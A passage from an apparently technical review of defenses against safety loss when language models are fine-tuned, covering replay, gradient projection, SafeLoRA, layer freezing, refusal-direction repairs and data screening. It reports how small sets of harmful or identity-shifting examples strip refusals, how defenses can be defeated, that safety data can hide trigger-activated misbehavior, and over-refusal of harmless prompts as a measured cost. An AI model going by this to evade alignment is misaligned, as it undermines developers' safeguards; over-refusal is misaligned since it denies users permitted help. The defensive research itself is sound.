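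Researchers soon used the same examples to protect aligned models. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), adding 2,483 of them to GSM8K training for Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the ASR to nearly 0% on two sets of harmful requests. Despite its title, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* also relies on supplied refusals and does not use the aligned model's outputs. With 50 randomly chosen safety examples among 20,000 from Alpaca, the ASR was 50.7%. It fell to 27.4% with 150 and 8.7% with 500, but only to 7.1% with 1,000. Of four types of safety example, refusals of harmful requests gave the most protection.

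Mixing in refusals failed to restore the model's original safety, which did not surprise Qi and colleagues. The original model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and imitating some refusals may not have the same effect. This makes sense if replay is new, shorter safety training rather than a way to restore the effects of the old training.

An experiment by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, supports this view. They sorted harmful requests by whether the aligned model already refused them, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models they tested, the requests that the model had answered unsafely gave better protection than those it already refused, though the latter should have worked well if replay were mainly a reminder. The more protective examples corrected a fault in the model's behavior.

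New lessons can also be bad ones. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They compared two public safety datasets and also tried having the model rewrite the stored answers itself:

| Safety data | Average ASR with the dataset's answers | Average ASR with answers rewritten by the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | – |
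| Aegis | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| BeaverTails | 59.2% | 21.5% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made the model much less safe than adding no safety data, which the researchers attribute to noisy examples. Having the aligned model rewrite the answers removed most of that harm, but also lost some of the benefit from the better dataset. The rewritten answers are only about as good as the model, so rewriting helps when the original answers are worse than that and hurts when they are better.

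This may also help explain why mixing in safety data gave a disappointing result in *SafeAnchor*. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and programming in turn, and its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Adding safety data from BeaverTails, at 10% of each training set, raised the score only to 64.8, while their full method reached 85.2. Another possible reason is that the score averages refusals with truthfulness and social bias, which examples of refusal may do little to improve.

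Safety examples can help regardless of what caused the loss of safety, but only with behavior that the examples cover. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models trained on answers that were acceptable in a research setting began to misbehave in a privacy-sensitive one. Generic safety data did not reliably prevent this, even at four times the amount of training data. Qi and colleagues found that mixing in safety examples can also hide misbehavior, which then appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase.

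### Separating the two signals

Most studies of replay test a single version of it, so they cannot show which training signal preserves safety. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested two signals, supplied answers and score matching, by training models with each alone, both or neither. Their main models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each learned three ordinary tasks in sequence: completing Python code, summarizing German news articles and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples.

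Every task used the same buffer of 500 examples from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. The buffer contained 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. The researchers kept only harmful requests that the aligned model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered. The responses in the buffer came from the dataset, and the scores came from running the aligned model on them.

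They measured ASR on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and over-refusal on two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and the harder OR-Bench-Hard. Other language models judged all the answers. The table gives the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders.

| Model and method | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
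| Mistral before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Score matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Score matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Supplied answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

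Score matching prevented the damage that fine-tuning did to Mistral, but the model still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, compared with slightly more than half before fine-tuning. The buffer contained only harmful requests that Mistral had refused, so score matching never directly trained it to keep a harmful answer. It also did nothing to make the model refuse requests that it had always answered.

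Using supplied answers to the same 500 requests lowered the attack success rate to 1.0%, far below its starting level. Mistral must therefore have started refusing many requests it used to answer, which recovering forgotten refusals cannot explain. The supplied answers also increased over-refusal fivefold on the harder test.

Llama, by contrast, was too cautious before fine-tuning. It answered few harmful requests but refused 72.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Training without replay cut those refusals to 11.1%, which many users would welcome, but it also made the model much more willing to help with harmful requests. Score matching undid both changes, because a retention method preserves the original model's behavior whether it is good or bad.

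Whether retention is enough therefore depends on the aligned model. Score matching worked well in *Unforgotten Safety* because the model had good behavior to retain. The researchers first gave Llama-2 thorough safety training on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. They then trained it on GSM8K, and the ASR rose to 66.0% without a defense but only to 0.5% with score matching, using a buffer of 250 examples. Elastic weight consolidation left the ASR at 44.8%. With score matching, the model solved 22.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary training.

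Using both signals gave results between the two extremes, and their effects were not additive. On Mistral, adding supplied answers lowered the ASR by 68.6 points without score matching and by 39.6 points with it. On Llama, the combination looks better than supplied answers alone, since over-refusal on XSTest fell from 24.9% to 10.5% with about the same ASR. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado set each coefficient only to 0 or 1, so other weightings might give a better balance. Equal coefficients do not give the signals equal strength, because one term measures log-probabilities and the other measures squared differences in scores.

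Several checks supported the main contrast. Replay changes the makeup of training batches and adds some training steps, but making these changes without either replay loss moved the average ASR by at most 3.3 points. Repeating one task order with three random seeds gave similar results. A Gemma model, tested on one task order, started at an ASR of 2.1% and ended at 15.4% without replay, 2.1% with score matching and 1.2% with supplied answers. The study did not vary buffer size or test deliberate attempts to get around refusals.

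### The order of the tasks

Without replay, all six possible task orders made both models less safe, but the size of the loss varied widely. Mistral's final ASR ranged from 57.9% to 76.2%, and Llama's from 19.6% to 52.1%. The highest values came when science questions were the last task.

The same data could do very different amounts of damage depending on when the model learned it. When Llama learned science questions first, its ASR rose from 5.8% to 10.4%. When it learned them after two other tasks, its ASR rose from 30.4% to 47.7% on average. Forgetting explains this difference more easily than the idea that the science questions taught a fixed amount of compliance, since earlier training may leave refusals closer to the point where a further change breaks them.

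A later task can also undo some of the damage. In one task order, Mistral's ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9% after the final task, code completion. But code is not protective in itself, because training on three successive batches of code examples raised the ASR by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 points in Llama.

With either replay signal, the order hardly affected the final ASR, which stayed between 6.2% and 8.8% in Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% in Llama. Replay did not noticeably interfere with the tasks either. Mistral's average code completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. A developer who checked only the ASR and task scores would miss the large rise in refusals of harmless requests that came with supplied answers.

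### Limiting over-refusal

Bianchi and colleagues had already found this problem in 2023. With 2,000 safety examples in its training data, their LLaMA model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. They suspected that the data contained too few harmless requests with alarming words. If such words appear only alongside refusals, a model can learn to refuse based on the words alone.

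Later experiments support that explanation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless requests in their buffer from 30% to 50%, using both replay signals and two of the task orders for Mistral. In one order, over-refusal on the harder test fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, while the ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, and the ASR rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in an eight-billion-parameter model. Adding one suspicious-looking harmless prompt for every harmful one cut refusals of such harmless prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%, but raised the ASR by three to five points.

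The harmless examples have to resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identified features of harmful requests that set off refusals, then created harmless requests containing them. These gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than ordinary instructions from Alpaca. In one experiment with Alpaca as the harmless data, refusals on a set of harmless questions rose from 10% to 67%. The user's own data probably provide little protection against over-refusal either, since word problems contain none of the features that set off refusals.

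### Refusals without the original direction

If fine-tuning makes a model stop refusing harmful requests by changing how it represents them, a developer could try to preserve the original representation. Researchers often summarize this representation with a refusal direction, which is the model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average activation on harmless ones. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) adds a penalty that keeps this direction stable during fine-tuning. Like score matching, this method uses the aligned model as the reference.

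Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested whether a stable direction goes with safe behavior. They calculated the direction r at one layer of each model before and after fine-tuning, and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when the direction has not turned at all. They then removed the direction from every activation x of the tuned model,

x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ᵀ x),

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and counted how many of its refusals disappeared. The test used 60 harmful prompts.

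| Method | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: refusals lost | Llama: similarity | Llama: refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.000 | 42% | 1.000 | 69% |
| Score matching | 0.976 | 32% | 0.995 | 71% |
| Supplied answers | 0.718 | 19% | 0.827 | 6% |
| Both | 0.960 | 30% | 0.992 | 54% |

The similarity did not predict safety. Without replay, the similarity for Mistral was 0.737 and the ASR was 69.6%. With supplied answers, the direction turned about as far, but the ASR was 1.0%. Score matching kept the direction almost unchanged but left an ASR of 46.7%. A stable direction indicates that the model still behaves much as it did before, so it suggests safety only if the model was already safe.

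The results for Llama also suggest that training on supplied answers can produce refusals that work differently. Removing the direction eliminated most refusals in the aligned model and in the model trained with score matching, but only 6% in the model trained on supplied answers. This fits the idea that the model learned to refuse afresh, but it isn't conclusive, because the experiment removed only one direction, calculated at one layer, and the new refusals might depend on another.

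Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried SafeLoRA, which changes the weights after fine-tuning and uses no safety examples. It estimates what safety training changed by comparing the aligned model with its pretrained version, then projects fine-tuning updates that fit poorly with those changes onto a safer set of directions. In Llama, this lowered the average ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%, bringing both closer to the aligned model's figures. In Mistral, the same setting left the ASR at 72.4%, slightly higher than with no defense. In a separate test on one task order, the strictest setting, which projects every update, lowered Mistral's ASR to 50.4%, almost exactly its level before fine-tuning.

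## Projecting updates away from safety directions

A developer can use a buffer of safety examples to check each training step instead of training on them. If a step would raise the loss on the safety examples, the developer removes the part that would raise it and applies the rest. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced this idea for image classifiers that learn many tasks in sequence.

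### The first-order rule

Let g be the gradient of the user's loss and g_safe the gradient of the average loss on the stored safety examples. A training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg. Over a small enough step the safety loss is almost linear, so

L_safe(θ − ηg) − L_safe(θ) ≈ −η g·g_safe.

A positive product g·g_safe means that the step also improves safety. A negative product means that it raises the safety loss.

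Lopez-Paz and Ranzato required the product to be zero or more for every earlier task separately, which meant solving a small optimization problem at each step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced these conditions with a single one on the average loss over a random batch of stored examples. If g·g_safe is negative, A-GEM uses the closest vector to g that meets the condition:

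g̃ = g − [(g·g_safe) / (g_safe·g_safe)] g_safe.

Taking the dot product of both sides with g_safe gives g̃·g_safe = 0, so to first order the new step leaves the safety loss unchanged. If the original gradient's dot product with g_safe is already positive, training proceeds as usual. The model can therefore become safer, which score matching doesn't allow.

In a model with two weights and g_safe = (0, 1), only the second weight affects the safety loss. If a batch of word problems gives g = (3, −1), its dot product with g_safe is −1, an incidental conflict. A-GEM changes the gradient to (3, 0), which keeps about 95% of its length. If a batch of harmful answers gives g = (0.2, −4), which acts almost entirely on refusal, A-GEM changes it to (0.2, 0), which keeps about 5%. The difference in learning speed is even larger, because a step along the projected gradient g̃ lowers the user's loss at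 a rate proportional to g·g̃. Learning from the word problems keeps 90% of its speed, while learning from the harmful answers keeps about 0.25%.

A large enough gradient from the fine-tuning data can outweigh a penalty, but A-GEM removes the component that conflicts with safety, however large it is. The method still fits the forgetting account best because it assumes that the rest of the update is useful, which is true for the word problems but hardly true for the harmful answers.

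*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the same projection to language models. It computes the safety gradient from a KL penalty toward the aligned model, and reports that safety held up even when much of the data was harmful. Neither the penalty nor the projection has any effect until the model has moved away from the aligned one. *Unforgotten Safety* tested A-GEM itself on harmless and poisoned data, and found that dark experience replay balanced safety and usefulness better.

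### What the rule misses

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state that the guarantee depends on two assumptions: the loss is locally linear, and the stored examples represent the old task. Both assumptions can fail for refusals.

A-GEM protects only average performance on the buffer, so it allows a step that makes the model better at refusing malware requests and equally worse at refusing fraud requests. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that the original method, which has separate conditions for each task, protects individual tasks better in the worst case. A buffer of refusals may also fail to measure other kinds of harm. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code became malicious but typically still refused explicit harmful requests. Training of that kind could produce a gradient like (4, 0), which doesn't conflict with g_safe, so the projection would leave it unchanged.

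Linearity fails if the aligned model is close to a minimum of the safety loss, where the damage depends on curvature, as in the formula Ung and colleagues used. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates that start out avoiding the safety directions don't keep doing so, because the curvature of the user's loss bends the path of training toward them. Movement along those directions then grows with the square of training time, as distance does under constant acceleration. Near a minimum, the safety loss grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with the fourth power of time, so training for twice as long would do 16 times the damage.

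The paper calls this effect invisible to all existing defenses, which seems too strong a claim for A-GEM. A method that fixes its safety directions before training cannot adjust when the training path curves, but A-GEM recalculates g_safe at every step and can correct for a conflict once one appears.

Some evidence also suggests that conflicting gradients are only part of the cause. A common explanation is that harmless data weaken safety through a small number of unusual examples whose gradients oppose the safety directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) concludes that such examples are sufficient to break safety but not necessary. Removing the worst examples would therefore not prevent the damage, which the paper traces to the late layers. These layers determine whether the model refuses a request it internally recognizes as harmful.

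### SafeLoRA: projecting the finished update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, apply a projection after fine-tuning. For each layer they calculate

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

where the unaligned weights usually come from the published base model. They treat V as a record of what safety training changed, although it also contains everything else the model learned in becoming a chatbot. They then compare the fine-tuning update ΔW with a projected version, CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F. If the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW in that layer.

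A-GEM removes movement against safety, while SafeLoRA keeps any movement, forward or backward, along the directions in which alignment changed the weights. If V is that change, the exact projection matrix, Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, gives Ĉ(−V) = −V, so an update that exactly reversed alignment would pass unchanged. SafeLoRA therefore works only if fine-tuning damages safety in some other way.

It evidently did in the tests by Hsu and colleagues. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with an ASR of 3.0%. The task score is the MT-Bench score (out of 10) for the harmful examples and Alpaca, and overlap with reference summaries for the other two datasets.

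| Fine-tuning data | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, SafeLoRA | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 9.7% | 3.9% | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| 100 harmful examples only | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 | 6.34 |

The attack success rate (ASR) here counts every answer without a refusal phrase. Many of the answers it counted did little harm, since the average harmfulness score after fine-tuning on Alpaca was only 2.25 out of 5.

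The best evidence for the method comes from the summarization task. The model scored 34% on it before fine-tuning, and it kept nearly all of its improvement when Hsu and colleagues projected about 11% of the layers. After fine-tuning on purely harmful data, they projected every layer, and the model ended with the same ASR as the original and almost the same MT-Bench score (6.34 against 6.31), most likely because the projection erased almost everything it had learned. That would also explain why Mistral returned to roughly its starting ASR when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the strictest setting.

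*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much of the benefit comes from the direction of the projection and how much from making the update smaller. In a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, a projection like SafeLoRA's left between 8% and 17% of the update's size. The control shrank the update to the same size without changing its direction, which amounts to merging the fine-tuned model with its aligned version. The model refused between 80% and 96% of harmful requests after projection, compared with between 28% and 78% after shrinking alone. Direction therefore matters, but a large part of the repair comes from undoing the fine-tuning. Against two attacks designed with a different weight repair in mind, shrinking worked as well as projecting.

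### RefusalGuard: protecting refusal inside the activations

*RefusalGuard* leaves the model's weights frozen and trains small modules that edit its hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Before fine-tuning, the developer finds a few directions in the aligned model's hidden states that control refusal. If the columns of B are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, then P = BBᵀ projects any vector onto the refusal subspace. The training loss is

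L = L_user + λ E ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²,

where h is a hidden state before the edit and h̃ the same state after it. The second term makes edits inside the refusal subspace costly and leaves all other edits free. This is a soft version of projection, and its inputs come from the user's data.

The main tests compared it with ordinary LoRA training on three sets of harmful requests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

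| Fine-tuning data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 35–40% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| 10 harmful examples | 69–75% | 0.9–2.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |

Accuracy in the last row is for GSM8K, which was not part of the training data there.

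LoRA changes weights and RefusalGuard edits hidden states, so the results in the table reflect the difference in training method as well as the penalty. Another experiment kept the method fixed and varied λ. The ASR fell from 41% with no penalty to 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5, while the task score fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and then 0.749. The penalty therefore accounts for much of RefusalGuard's protection.

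The harmfulness scores cast doubt on the lowest figures. After training on the ten harmful examples, the protected Llama model refused 99% of requests in one test set, yet 21% of its answers were rated at or near the top of the harmfulness scale. These figures can't both be right if refusals are harmless, so either the refusal measure or the harmfulness judge was unreliable.

*RefusalGuard* also argues that generic catastrophic forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of safety, because fine-tuning displaces and distorts the particular structures that produce refusals. In one run, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41% over 1,000 steps as the hidden states for harmful prompts moved steadily away from the original refusal subspace. Their activity within that subspace also became concentrated in fewer directions.

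These measurements show where the damage occurs more than why. Learning mathematics could distort the refusal subspace as a side effect, which would still count as forgetting here. The paper bases its conclusion mainly on a model trained on ten harmful examples, where learned compliance is the more natural explanation. To show that the damage is specific to refusal, the paper would have to compare the drift with that of directions unrelated to safety. Like other methods that assume forgetting, the defense also takes the aligned model's refusals as its standard. In the experiments of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, however, a well-preserved refusal direction did not predict safety.

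### When the damage moves elsewhere

Freezing the layers that carry refusal is the most extreme way to protect them, because no update can change their weights in any direction. Lee and colleagues tested freezing on six aligned models from four families.

To locate the layers, they fine-tuned each model on harmful examples, then ran it and its aligned version on the same text. They replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state with the aligned model's, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, doing this at layer 15 restored most refusals. The later layers could evidently still produce a refusal when given the aligned model's hidden state.

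The researchers then froze the first 18 layers, enough to cover the damaged region, and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. The model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before fine-tuning. Refusals now returned only when the researchers replaced the hidden state at layer 27 or 28. In all six models, the refusal rate stayed at or below 4% and the damage moved above the frozen layers.

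Refusals often fell even when fewer layers could be trained. When only the first four layers could change, refusals fell to 32% or less in every model. When only the last layer could change, four models refused 13% of requests or less, but the other two, both OLMo models, still refused 66% to 96%.

Refusal rates slightly understate how well freezing worked, because they don't count safe answers that aren't standard refusals. Across the six models, these made up 30% of answers with the layers frozen, up from 7% without freezing. Many of them repeated the request and added that it was illegal or unethical. A safety classifier rated fewer answers unsafe when the layers were frozen, and in one OLMo model the unsafe share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%.

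The amount of harmful data made a large difference. With five harmful examples, the frozen Llama model still refused 91% to 96% of requests. It held up at ten but had failed by 25. Lee and colleagues also trained it on 100 examples of an ordinary task with some harmful ones mixed in:

| Harmful share of the data | Refusals, no freezing | Refusals, first 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
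| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The model learned the ordinary task in every case. Freezing can therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples, but it can't stop a customer who chooses what share of the data is harmful. When the data reward compliance strongly enough, the model learns to comply through the weights that aren't frozen. This is a practical case of the (4, 0) problem, where the harmful update lies outside the protected directions.

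The study also weakens one piece of evidence for learned compliance, the *DataShield* finding that fine-tuned models still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones internally. Lee and colleagues saw the same separation after harmful training, but base models with no safety training separated the prompts almost as well. The ability may come from pretraining, so finding it after fine-tuning is weak evidence that safety training survived.

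### Writing refusal back after training

If fine-tuning has only weakened the signal for refusal, a developer could strengthen it again. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, describe a method, SPECTRA, that writes the aligned model's refusal direction r into the weights of the tuned model. For a weight matrix W in one chosen layer, the new weights are

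W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W,

where Π projects onto the outputs that W produces most strongly for harmful prompts. If the layer used to output h, it now outputs h + (α rᵀΠh) r. The added refusal signal should be strong for harmful prompts, whose outputs lie largely in that space, and weak for ordinary ones.

Chhabra and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. In a Gemma finance model, the ASR fell from 21% to 0% on plain harmful requests and from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful requests about finance. In a Llama-2 medical model, it fell from 28.8% to 11.6% on harmful medical requests. But all three Llama-2 models already had an ASR of 0% on plain harmful requests, so the method mostly made them harder to jailbreak. The refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, but this is an easy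 test of over-refusal because few of those instructions look harmful.

The team also found that, in the medical Llama model, the signal along the refusal direction at the repaired layer was about a quarter weaker than in the aligned model. Almost all of that loss came from weaker input from earlier layers, not from the layer's own weights. The repair compensates for the original damage but does not reverse it.

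SPECTRA assumes that the rest of the model will still respond to the refusal signal, which is plausible when refusal has faded as a side effect. Similar attempts worked much less well after training on harmful data. Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction to the hidden states of a damaged Llama model, and their best setting raised refusals only to 37%. In a Qwen model, refusals reached 98%, but the model also refused 66% of harmless prompts. Replacing the whole hidden state restored nearly all refusals in Llama, but using only the most important direction of that replacement restored between 0% and 39% as many. In one OLMo model, a single direction was almost enough. The contrast with the domain models fits the distinction between forgetting and learned compliance, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because SPECTRA edits weights and Lee and colleagues edited activations.

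Lee and colleagues tested another repair, which removed the two largest components of the weight update. After short training, it restored refusals to at least 76% in four models, but the damage can grow with more training. When more of Llama's weights were trainable, the repaired model refused 85% of requests after one pass through the harmful data but only 34% after eight. An attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it completely.

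### The one-process objection

One might object that the distinction between forgetting and learned compliance is therefore pointless. Whether a model loses its French or its refusals, it has followed a gradient that raised the loss on something it learned earlier. The first-order rule describes both cases without referring to safety. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the projection in reverse, removing the parts of safety training that would damage general abilities. On this view, safety researchers have rediscovered catastrophic forgetting and can borrow its remedies.

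The objection is probably right that a gradient step has no separate mode for forgetting. But the rule explains how one step does damage, and a developer also has to know what the data will keep rewarding after that step. The word problems conflict with refusal only incidentally. The model can learn all the mathematics along (3, 0), and after that the data no longer push against refusal. Harmful answers directly teach the model to comply, so its loss on those examples stays high as long as it refuses. Every later batch then pushes toward compliance again and may succeed through a direction that nobody protected, as happened when Lee and colleagues froze the layers.

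The cause of the safety loss therefore still determines whether the developer can trust the fine-tuning data and keep every example, or should remove or change some of them.

Someone has to look at what the training examples teach to tell which case applies, because the gradients alone don't show it. The hospital that wants its model to answer questions about drug doses could also produce a gradient like (0.2, −4) if the safety buffer contains refusals of similar questions. A-GEM would then block that correction as thoroughly as it would block training on fraud.

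## Screening training data for examples that teach obedience or bad character

Before fine-tuning, a developer can try to find and remove examples that would teach the model to obey or to behave badly. The usual tool is a content filter, a classifier that flags examples containing material such as violence or fraud. Content filters work well when openly harmful answers are mixed with ordinary ones, but much worse when every example is harmless in itself.

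### Harmless examples that change the model's identity

Identity-shifting data, such as the ten obedient-identity examples from 2023, are the clearest case of dangerous data that a content filter would miss, because neither the requests nor the answers are harmful. The danger is that the model generalizes from obeying harmless requests to obeying harmful ones. A developer who knew about this method could search for statements about obedience, but data can also affect a model's identity in less obvious ways.

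Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* that deleting phrases such as "as an AI" from training data made fine-tuned models less safe. The dataset was about Singapore's culture, and GPT-4 had written the answers, thousands of which contained such a phrase. After training on a simplified version of the dataset, Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of 5,000 harmful questions. When the researchers deleted the phrases and trained the model again, the figure rose to 39.3%. Adding an instruction to act as a tourist guide raised it to 64.2%, but with the phrases left in, the same instruction raised it only to 4.5%. The deletion had a smaller effect on the other two models, raising the figure from 24.0% to 38.0% for Mistral and from 4.3% to 5.8% for Qwen2.

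Li and colleagues believe the phrases strengthen the model's safety training by reminding it that it is a language model. The phrases may also have worked as a mild form of replay, since GPT-4 often used them when warning that it lacked current information, which is close to a refusal. Under either explanation, the harm came from something missing from the data, which a filter that only removes examples can't restore.

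### Scoring each example for compliance

*DataShield* uses the aligned model's own activations to find harmless examples that weaken safety. Zhang and colleagues start with 100 harmful requests and pair each with one answer that complies and one that refuses. They run the aligned model over these texts and record h_l(x, y), the average activation at layer l over the tokens of answer y to request x. The compliance direction is the difference between the averages for the two kinds of answer:

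v_l = mean h_l(x, y_comply) − mean h_l(x, y_refuse).

Every layer gives such a direction, but some layers separate the two kinds of answer more cleanly. To choose one, the researchers project the activations onto v_l and calculate

separation(l) = B_l / (B_l + W_l),

where B_l is the variation between the complying and refusing groups and W_l the variation within them. A score near 1 means that the groups hardly overlap. The best layer was the 14th in both Llama models they tested and the 19th in Qwen2.5-7B.

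Each training example then gets a score for how far it would push the model toward compliance:

shift(x) = v̂ · [h(x, y_data) − h(x, y_own)].

Here v̂ is the direction at the chosen layer, scaled to length 1, y_data is the answer in the dataset, and y_own is the answer that the aligned model would give. The subtraction matters because a model learns little from an answer it would have given anyway. Writing a new answer to every prompt takes time, so in practice the researchers replace h(x, y_own) with the activation at the last token of the prompt. They then rank the examples and remove those with the highest scores. Ranking 10,000 Alpaca examples took half an hour on one graphics processor, while a method that trains a separate ranking model took 40 hours on two.

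The score should be highest for examples where the aligned model would refuse but the training answer complies. These are the right examples to check for learned compliance, but if a hospital wants its model to stop refusing questions about drug doses, the filter would tend to remove the examples it needs.

### Does the model still recognize harm?

*DataShield* assumes that a model fine-tuned on harmless data can still recognize a harmful request but has become more willing to comply. To test this, Zhang and colleagues calculated a second direction, the average activation on harmless prompts minus the average on harmful ones. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the compliance direction in the middle layers, so a model can change along one but not the other.

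They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary data and gave it harmful requests from the DirectHarm4 test set. The activations moved only slightly toward the harmless side, while compliance rose considerably from the middle layers onward. Harmful and harmless prompts also stayed clearly separated in a two-dimensional plot of the activations.

These measurements don't rule out forgetting. The compliance direction runs from refusing to complying, so any model that refuses less will probably move along it, whether it has learned to obey or lost its refusals as a side effect. The separation between prompts is weak evidence, since Lee and colleagues saw it in base models too.

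The filtering experiments are more informative because, if harmless data weakened safety only by moving the weights, answers further along the compliance direction would have no obvious reason to do more damage. The researchers trained each model on only the 1,000 highest-scoring or the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. In a separate experiment, they trained on 10,000 random examples, with and without the 2,000 that scored highest. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

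| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Highest 1,000 | Lowest 1,000 | All 10,000 | Without the top 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 63.8% | 1.5% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 12.8% | 91.0% | 2.0% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 47.0% | 0.8% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 84.8% | 3.3% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
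| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5% | 83.5% | 10.2% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

A thousand examples chosen at random produced an attack success rate (ASR) between 21.5% and 37.0%, so the score does find examples that weaken safety more than most. The high-scoring Dolly examples were mostly long answers to open-ended questions or requests for ideas. One explained how to fake a fever to stay home from school, but another was an innocent reflection on being a parent. The low-scoring examples mostly asked the model to classify something or find a fact in a passage.

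In five of the six cases, fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring examples left the model with a lower ASR than before. This may not be a real gain in safety, because a model trained on very short answers may also reply briefly to harmful requests, leaving little harmful text for the judge to find. The tests used only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless ones.

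Llama Guard, a content filter, was surprisingly good at finding damaging examples in Dolly, but it couldn't tell which of the rest were safe. Fine-tuning Llama-3 on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard ranked most suspicious produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 82.5%, not far below the 91.0% from *DataShield*'s ranking. The 1,000 that Llama Guard ranked safest still produced 66.8%, compared with 2.0% for *DataShield*'s safest 1,000. Oddly, both Llama Guard sets did more damage than a random sample, which makes the random figure hard to trust as a baseline.

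Removing the top fifth lowered the ASR in every case. The choice of examples mattered, since Llama-3's ASR was 60.0% when *DataShield* chose which examples to remove from Dolly and between 62.5% and 78.5% when four other methods removed the same number. But 60.0% was still nearly five times the starting level. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance to the cumulative effect of all the examples. If they are right, no filter that keeps most of the data can remove the whole effect.

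### Screening for character traits

A compliance score might miss data that teach malice, because a malicious model can still refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a similar method that works for any trait a developer can describe in words. The main tests covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts).

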